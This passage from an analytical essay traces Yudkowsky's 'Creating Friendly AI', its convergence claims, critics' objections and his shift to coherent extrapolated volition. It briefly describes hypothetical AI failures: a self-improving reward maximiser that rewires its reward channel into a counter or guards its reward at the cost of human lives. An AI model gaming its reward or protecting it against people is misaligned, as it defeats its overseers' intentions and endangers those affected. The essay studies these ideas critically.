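Yudkowsky defends the fairness of the procedure with the example of two children arguing over a candy bar. The boy says he should get all of it, and the girl says they should split it evenly. Giving him three-quarters would be a compromise between the two demands, but the fair division is half each. In the same way, if 95 per cent of humanity agrees that equal shares are irreducibly fair, it makes no difference that the other 5 per cent each think they should get the entire solar system. He would allow compromise on higher-level questions but settle the most basic question of what is fair by majority vote.

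The example is awkward for Yudkowsky's argument. Averaging the children's demands gives the three-quarters share he rejects, and a vote between them would be a tie. The case for an equal split depends on nearly everyone outside the quarrel already agreeing that it is fair. Such agreement is plausible for a candy bar that belongs to nobody, but less so if the boy made it or the girl hasn't eaten since yesterday.

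Yudkowsky didn't think anything in the personality layer would affect the final outcome. If something did, he would settle it by a majority vote of "normative" humanity, meaning people as they would be if they reasoned without bias or error. If the AI had to decide before it knew what "normative" meant, it could use a vote of humanity as it is.

### How much convergence would be enough

A single solution that every starting point leads to was the ideal. CFAI would settle for less, provided that the result met three requirements.

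The AI's morality must converge at least as far as ordinary human intuitions do. Yudkowsky guessed that at least 95 per cent of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. That much agreement is enough to distinguish a Friendly AI from, in his example, an AI that values cats, but it leaves open nearly every question that people argue about.

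The result must also be at least as good as any that a living human could develop, or an uploaded human who had improved himself to superintelligence. If the AI isn't plainly safer than such a person, the difference in risk should be small compared with the risk of a catastrophe, such as biological warfare, while everyone waits. This standard compares the AI with the alternatives, so an AI could meet it while still carrying some of its programmers' opinions.

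Finally, what any individual could gain or lose from the remaining differences must be tiny compared with what everyone gains, or the differences must be too unpredictable to exploit. If people mainly want things for themselves, this would remove most reasons for fighting over who builds the AI. But a share of the solar system wouldn't compensate someone who believes that the AI will permit a grave sin.

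### Having a cause and having a stamp

Programmer-independence is a claim about what would have happened with different programmers. No design could remove the programmers from an AI's causal history, which CFAI traces from the Big Bang through evolution to their keystrokes. Yudkowsky's simplest illustration is a blob that swims towards food whether it starts out facing east or west. Its starting direction affects its movements but not its destination.

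In June 2002 Eugen Leitl, a member of the Extropians mailing list, told Yudkowsky that a seed AI would belong to whoever built it: "If you make it, it's most assuredly yours." Yudkowsky replied that being one of an AI's causes is different from putting a personal stamp on it. He said the programmers would serve only as samples of humanity. The AI would study their judgements to find the process that produced them, and would absorb only what wasn't specific to those programmers. If Leitl turned out to be saner than Yudkowsky, a Friendly AI would have no special reason to listen to Yudkowsky, even if he had built it. Yudkowsky wrote that any other "sufficiently competent" group could have ended up with exactly the same result.

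If a group counts as competent only when its AI reaches the right outcome, the claim is true by definition. To test the claim, someone has to define competence without mentioning the outcome.

CFAI first demonstrates convergence with a small example. After thousands of instructions giving vehicles a speed of 40 miles per hour, Yudkowsky's traffic-control "Travel AI" expects the same speed for the next vehicle. It could reach this expectation by predicting what the programmer will say, by looking for the simplest pattern in the instructions, or by inferring that the programmer has a general rule in mind.

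Even a faint expectation can guide the AI. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that its goal stays the same over time and a 10 per cent chance that the programmer will say 40, which together give a 1 per cent chance that 40 is right. If a falling refrigerator then kills all the programmers, and nothing counts against 40, the AI will still send the vehicle off, though with perhaps a hundredth of the usual priority.

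If the programmers had spent four thousand instructions asking for 30, the Travel AI would have favoured 30. It resists its programmers' latest instruction, but that is a much weaker property than reaching the same answer regardless of who programs it.

### Would different programmers really get the same AI?

Yudkowsky's larger claim is that if two people who both want a programmer-independent AI each teach one with the full CFAI design, they will "quite probably" end up with two identical AIs. His argument for this has roughly four steps:

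1. The reasons people give for their moral judgements are more alike than the judgements themselves.
2. An AI can learn those reasons from a few programmers and discard whatever is peculiar to them.
3. Without error and selfishness, what humans have in common points to a single morality.
4. AIs that start from different programmers' principles will therefore arrive at the same one.

The case for shared reasons comes from evolutionary psychology. A man whose philosophy is "Look out for John Doe" will persuade nobody except John Doe, so people learn to argue in terms their listeners accept. The longer someone keeps asking why they hold a view, the more general those terms become. Yudkowsky adds that it doesn't much matter if the reasons are insincere, since even a rationalisation has to appeal to something the audience shares. This makes it plausible that two AIs would differ less than the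 two programmers who taught them. But most people argue with members of their own culture, and Yudkowsky concedes that some of the shared reasons are only cultural. Two programmers from the same city could therefore agree on all their reasons, even if people from other cultures would reject them.

To discard what is peculiar to its programmers, the AI must know what other people are like. Hibbard pointed out that the AI couldn't apply CFAI's definition until it was superintelligent, because it would have to know most humans well enough to separate their minds into layers. Until then, the programmers would choose the values that guided its learning. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI shouldn't be meddling in the world anyway. Hibbard agreed that its access should be limited but noted that it would still need contact with large numbers of people. An AI could read about humanity without acting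 on it, so these requirements are compatible. The harder problem is that the AI would use its programmers' idea of bias to decide which of their beliefs were biases.

The idea that humans share a single underlying morality is the most doubtful of the four. Ben Goertzel (2002), an AI researcher building a system called Novamente, argued that nearly all cultures share basic values such as valuing human life and protecting children. But the moral rules people derive from these values vary enormously. For example, most Americans accepted capital punishment, while people in many other countries found it barbaric.

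CFAI would reply that the shared values are what count, and that the AI would derive better rules from them once it had removed false beliefs and rationalisations. This is probably right for some disputes. People who disagree about capital punishment often disagree about whether it deters murder. But they may also disagree about whether a murderer deserves to die, which statistics can't settle. Goertzel observed that the value people give to fetuses and cows varies by culture and individual, which suggests that the shared value of life doesn't determine whose life it covers.

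Yudkowsky's figures don't help much here, because he cites no survey for his 95 per cent and his examples, extermination and a claim to the whole solar system, are cases on which people agree unusually well. A majority of that size can also be wrong, as he knew. In his 2003 reply to Hibbard, he called the twentieth century barbaric by the standards of his own time and thought that future people would almost certainly judge his time barbaric too. He considered it as unfair for one civilisation to leave a permanent mark on the next billion years as for one person to do so, and he wanted an AI that could improve morally as people do.

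That is a good reason to count the votes of idealised people rather than actual ones. It also means that the AI must decide what qualifies as an improvement before it counts any votes, and it begins with its programmers' views on that. Hibbard had complained that the institute left words like "valid" and "good" undefined, but in 2005 he accepted that its newer theory, which Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), had removed this ambiguity.

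Different starting points can lead to the same end only if they aren't too different. CFAI requires programmers to give the AI an explicit decision to converge, a prejudice against circular logic, a willingness to absorb and correct the programmers' principles, and several safeguards against catastrophic error. These requirements begin to define competence without mentioning the outcome. They also exclude many people. For example, a programmer who believed that scripture was the foundation of morality, and that no amount of reflection could overrule it, wouldn't build such an AI.

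Yudkowsky's answer to programmers who simply wanted influence was that he thought nearly everyone would agree programmers shouldn't have undue influence over an AI, so independence was itself one of the values on which people converge. But people may agree about this mainly when somebody else is the programmer. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard worried more about an AI that accurately learned the values of its rich and powerful masters and dominated everyone else for their benefit than about one that failed to learn human values.

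Small differences might matter even among people who accept CFAI's starting principles. Yudkowsky, for example, had based his whole philosophy for a year or two on the mere possibility that an objective morality exists. He later decided that he should also give weight to the possibility that there isn't one. In a footnote he observes, "Sometimes, the ordering of the graph makes a big difference". He counted his change of mind as a success for self-correction, but he wasn't sure whether an AI should settle such questions by a general rule or case by case, and two competent programmers could easily choose differently.

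Goertzel doubted that the AI would stay near human values. He expected abstract values, such as creating new patterns, to survive repeated self-modification better than a concrete one like being good to humans, which he thought unnatural for a mind so unlike ours. AIs from different programmers might then converge on something no human wanted. He admitted that this rested on his unproven theory of mind. He wrote that nobody could calculate the odds, but that Yudkowsky seemed to think they were low, while he thought they were extremely high.

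Today's language models offer a rough check on whether convergence happens without a special design. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked a range of popular models to describe a large number of politically relevant people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then compared the moral assessments in the answers. The assessments differed between models from different parts of the world. They also differed among American models over progressive values, and between Chinese models aimed at international users and those aimed at domestic ones. Buyl and colleagues concluded that a model's ideological stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview.

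The same model also gave different assessments in different languages, so the creators' views can't fully explain the differences, and the text a model learned from in each language probably matters too. These differences don't refute Yudkowsky's claim, because nobody built these models to trace moral judgements back to their causes and rewrite their own goals, as CFAI's AI would. But they make it unlikely that an AI would lose its makers' outlook just by learning from many people.

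## Why Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute set the document aside

In May 2004, less than three years after releasing CFAI, Yudkowsky replaced its account of what Friendliness is. Under his new proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He presented CEV as an update to the part of his theory that describes the goal, so it didn't replace the rest of CFAI. But he also wrote that his younger self "didn't get the theory right on his first try, not even close", although he could still see the new model's foundations in the old work.

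Yudkowsky went further in a notice on his personal website, writing, "Most of my old writing is horrifically obsolete." He told visitors to assume that a different person of the same name had written anything from 2001 or earlier, and he called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". That includes CFAI, but the notice covers everything he wrote in those years, and he doesn't explain in it what was wrong with any of that work.

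Yudkowsky used the word "obsolete" freely. He called the CEV essay obsolete two days after drafting it and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. Yet he published the essay and still referred readers to it at the end of 2008. The website notice is therefore good evidence that he no longer endorsed CFAI, but weaker evidence that he thought its central ideas were wrong.

The institute didn't treat the document as withdrawn. After renaming itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it reissued CFAI as a PDF with no warning in the opening pages. Those pages still include praise from Goertzel and K. Eric Drexler, who is known for his early books on nanotechnology. The preface still invites comments on the "current version", although the version history ends at 1.0.

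### The reasons he gave in 2008

Yudkowsky explained his change of mind in a series of autobiographical essays in September 2008. In one of them, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he writes that until 2000 he had wanted to build any superintelligence as fast as possible, by whatever method looked promising, because he assumed that such progress held no danger. He first added Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case life had no objective meaning, which he considered unlikely. In 2001 he gave up an earlier idea for an open-source AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he still expected the institute to start coding as soon as it had the money. Looking back, he thought he should have stopped and rethought everything.

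He finally stopped because of an insight that came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. As he recounts in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the story involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any mind planning them. He noticed that this effect, human intelligence and natural selection all restrict the future to a narrow range of outcomes, and he called anything that does so an optimization process. Such a process will steer towards its target, however worthless. He then reexamined an AI design of his from 1997 and saw that it would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

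*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to late 2002. He concluded that he had to say he was not ready to write code, an admission he thought lost a researcher a great deal of status in a field that respected working projects. He had previously argued that his project was the best available and that the risk of going ahead without full knowledge was worth taking. He now saw that a fatal design would kill everyone, however good the arguments for trying it.

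Yudkowsky doesn't name CFAI in any of these three essays, and the design he condemns predates it by four years. He explicitly criticises his 2001 strategy, but applying that criticism to CFAI's mechanisms is an inference. The best evidence for it is a list in *My Naturalistic Awakening* of ideas that sound sensible when applied to an agent with goals but don't translate when one pictures a bare optimization process. The list includes judging wisely between goals, a system deliberately changing its goals, and an AI realising that its programmers meant to ask for something else, all of which CFAI depends on. On this reading, Yudkowsky had described what a good AI would think without showing what physical process would make it think so.

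Yudkowsky's standard of evidence had also changed. He had trusted CFAI because it handled every failure he could imagine. Elsewhere in the 2008 series, he decided that being unable to imagine a plan failing was no protection. He wanted to understand Friendly AI as well as the physicist E. T. Jaynes had understood probability theory, so that he could show why only one way of doing it was correct.

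CFAI had also allowed an AI to be somewhat risky if waiting was riskier. By 2008 Yudkowsky distrusted such comparisons, writing that he "was not being graded on a curve". Comparing risks is still a reasonable way to choose between two dangerous options. His better point was that people who don't know how an AI could fail can't estimate the risk of building it, so they can't reliably compare that risk with the risk of waiting.

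Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, objected in the comments that the new strategy was risky too. He thought that anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that somebody else would build a powerful AI first. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome faster. That reply addresses Legg's concern about someone else building AI first, but not the difficulty of testing a theory of Friendliness without a design.

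### Asking for technical assurance

In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list post from January 2005, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that before he was ready he would need a model of the AI that put essentially all of its probability on Friendly outcomes. As an example of the right standard, he cited Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, which describes a mechanical logic unit with a failure probability of 10^-64, even though its atoms behave probabilistically. For an AI, he wanted an "invariant", a property that the AI could prove it would keep however many times it rewrote itself.

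Yudkowsky recognised that people could prove the wrong thing. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, acts to maximise the reward it receives. If someone built a self-improving version and proved that it would always maximise its "reward channel", the AI might redefine that channel as an internal counter and keep increasing the number. The theorem would still be true, but the AI would be useless. If the AI instead worked exactly as Hutter specified, it would protect its reward at the expense of everything else, including human lives.

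Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to check its code against the invariant, and also to check the invariant against its programmers' intentions. It would examine everything that had led to its creation, including the programmers' fallible thinking, and report whatever a human would call a mistake. This is very close to CFAI's causal validity semantics, but he now wanted a formal procedure, and he admitted that he hadn't worked out how to write one.

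He divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants that a self-improving AI can provably keep.
2. Build an AI that proves it keeps one of them.
3. Find a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant.
4. "Intend something good."

Yudkowsky expected near-certainty about the hardware but suggested perhaps 90 per cent confidence that the invariant would match the programmers' intention. Even if the AI were certain to keep its invariant, the programmers would have only a 90 per cent chance of getting what they meant. Proofs would make the AI stable, but most of the risk would remain in translating human intentions into machine goals, the problem "Creating Friendly AI" had tried to solve.

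### What CEV replaced

CEV begins with the difference between what people choose and what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it's in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his "volition". For harder questions, the AI would ask what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wished he were, and had grown up further with other people.

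Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. It would then leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

The AI would extrapolate everybody's volition in this way and act where the results agreed strongly enough. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecake, but not filling everyone's life with it. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would stop rather than guess.

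CFAI had used the programmers as samples of humanity, but CEV would include everyone alive, so a programmer's volition would count for no more than anyone else's. The AI could model populations approximately where it didn't need individual detail. Yudkowsky let the extrapolated majority decide whether chimpanzees should count later.

CFAI's AI was supposed to develop its own moral philosophy and become a better moral judge than its makers. Under the new proposal, CEV, the AI instead predicts how human moral thinking would develop. Yudkowsky wanted this to be a factual question whose answer had no moral authority, so someone who disagreed with the result would have no duty to change their mind. This improves on CFAI because the AI no longer needs good moral judgement before it can recognise good moral judgement. But the programmers must still define what counts as knowing more or becoming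 the person one wishes to be, and with a bad definition the AI would give a precise answer to the wrong question.

Yudkowsky kept renormalization after the change. The programmers would write only an "initial dynamic", the first procedure for extrapolating volitions, and humanity's extrapolated volition could then rewrite it or replace it with something entirely different. This is why he refused to start by giving each person a separate wish. Humanity's extrapolated volition could change a collective procedure into an individual one, but he saw no way for separate individual procedures to redesign the rules connecting them.

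### What the programmers would still decide

Yudkowsky wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He accepted that the programmers' choices could have a huge effect on the future. Different initial dynamics might lead to the same final dynamic or to different ones, each satisfactory by its own standard. He didn't much mind which, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. He now relied less on convergence than he had in 2001, and more on the fairness of the starting procedure.

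Yudkowsky argued for that procedure by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are competent, cautious and afraid of ruining the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that could rescue him from his deepest errors and that he would want them to follow too. He thought they would tell the American not to trust his present self, to extrapolate a wiser one, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims.

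This is a good argument for restraint if builders suspect they may be badly wrong, but not if they are sure of their values or simply want power. As in his dispute with Hibbard, Yudkowsky assumed that technical skill and moral caution go together. He worried more about well-meaning university researchers, who he thought were far more likely than terrorists to build an AI first.

Yudkowsky proposed several limits for programmers who accept the argument. They mustn't adjust a running CEV to get an outcome they prefer, though they may stop it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the first definition of volition failed, they could try others, up to about three in all. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while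 choosing among sixteen would give them four. But these are rules of professional conduct, which the programmers would have to enforce on themselves.

The ban on steering has a serious drawback. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 per cent of people would care about fairness once the AI had extrapolated their volitions. The other 80 per cent might then let anyone create innocent minds and torture them. CFAI had cited the same danger in arguing for a Sysop. In 2004 he called the outcome "a real possibility" but refused to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, because the programmers would then be deciding for everybody. He guessed that the extrapolated majority would adopt one itself.

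If it didn't, the Last Judge might be the only protection. But Yudkowsky was certain that something in even a very good future would horrify people today, just as interracial marriage in 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. A judge could therefore veto moral progress by mistake. He thought a finished theory of Friendly AI might show whether a judge was necessary, and he left the question open.

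### From the Sysop to a temporary guardian

By 2004 Yudkowsky was no longer sure that a Sysop should always stop people from affecting one another without permission. He wrote that he had once wanted to rule out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but now thought this would destroy a great deal of human nature, some of it good. Infants were his hardest case. An AI that followed only an infant's own volition might turn the infant into a strange super-infant, because the idea that infants should grow up into ordinary humans comes from their genes and parents, not their own minds.

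Yudkowsky still liked the idea of a superintelligence that changed the background rules of life. He suggested a small set of rules that people could learn and understand, which would work like laws of nature and give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". As people became wiser, they would gradually take over by voting directly. But he kept this out of the initial dynamic because it was his guess about what people would want.

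Yudkowsky held a similar view in late 2008. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and vanish when nobody needed it, but he again said he had no right to program this preference into an AI. The essay was part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who replied that wanting an AI to follow a fair procedure was still Yudkowsky's own wish, and that many people would see the attempt to put such an AI in charge as an act of war.

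Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie equally isn't on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it, even though both act on their values. The two do differ, but people sharing a pie can see the slices and object, whereas CEV would act on the wishes of extrapolated people whom nobody has met, so Hanson's objection about consent is harder to answer than his objection about whose wish it is.

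### What survived

Yudkowsky still wanted an AI that could outgrow its makers' morality. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked how to build an AI that becomes "more ethical than you". They imagined Archimedes building a long-lasting AI with the fixed moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. Random changes to its values wouldn't help, because most would be foolish, and he shouldn't give it an exaggerated version of Greek ethics either.

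They asked what strategy Archimedes should follow in building an AI if nobody could tell him which of his beliefs were wrong. The AI would need to recognise at least some later changes as moral progress, even though Archimedes knew no more about ethics than his contemporaries. Yudkowsky had demanded nearly the same of a "truly perfect" Friendly AI in 2001.

In their chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared the problem to chess. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't have beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov, but they could define winning, and the machine found better moves than they could. Nobody can yet define moral progress in the same way. In 2001 Yudkowsky had offered shapers, anchors and causal validity semantics as a way for an AI to find the definition itself. He and Bostrom proposed no such mechanism, and said that people would first have to understand the structure of ethical questions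 as well as they understood that of chess.
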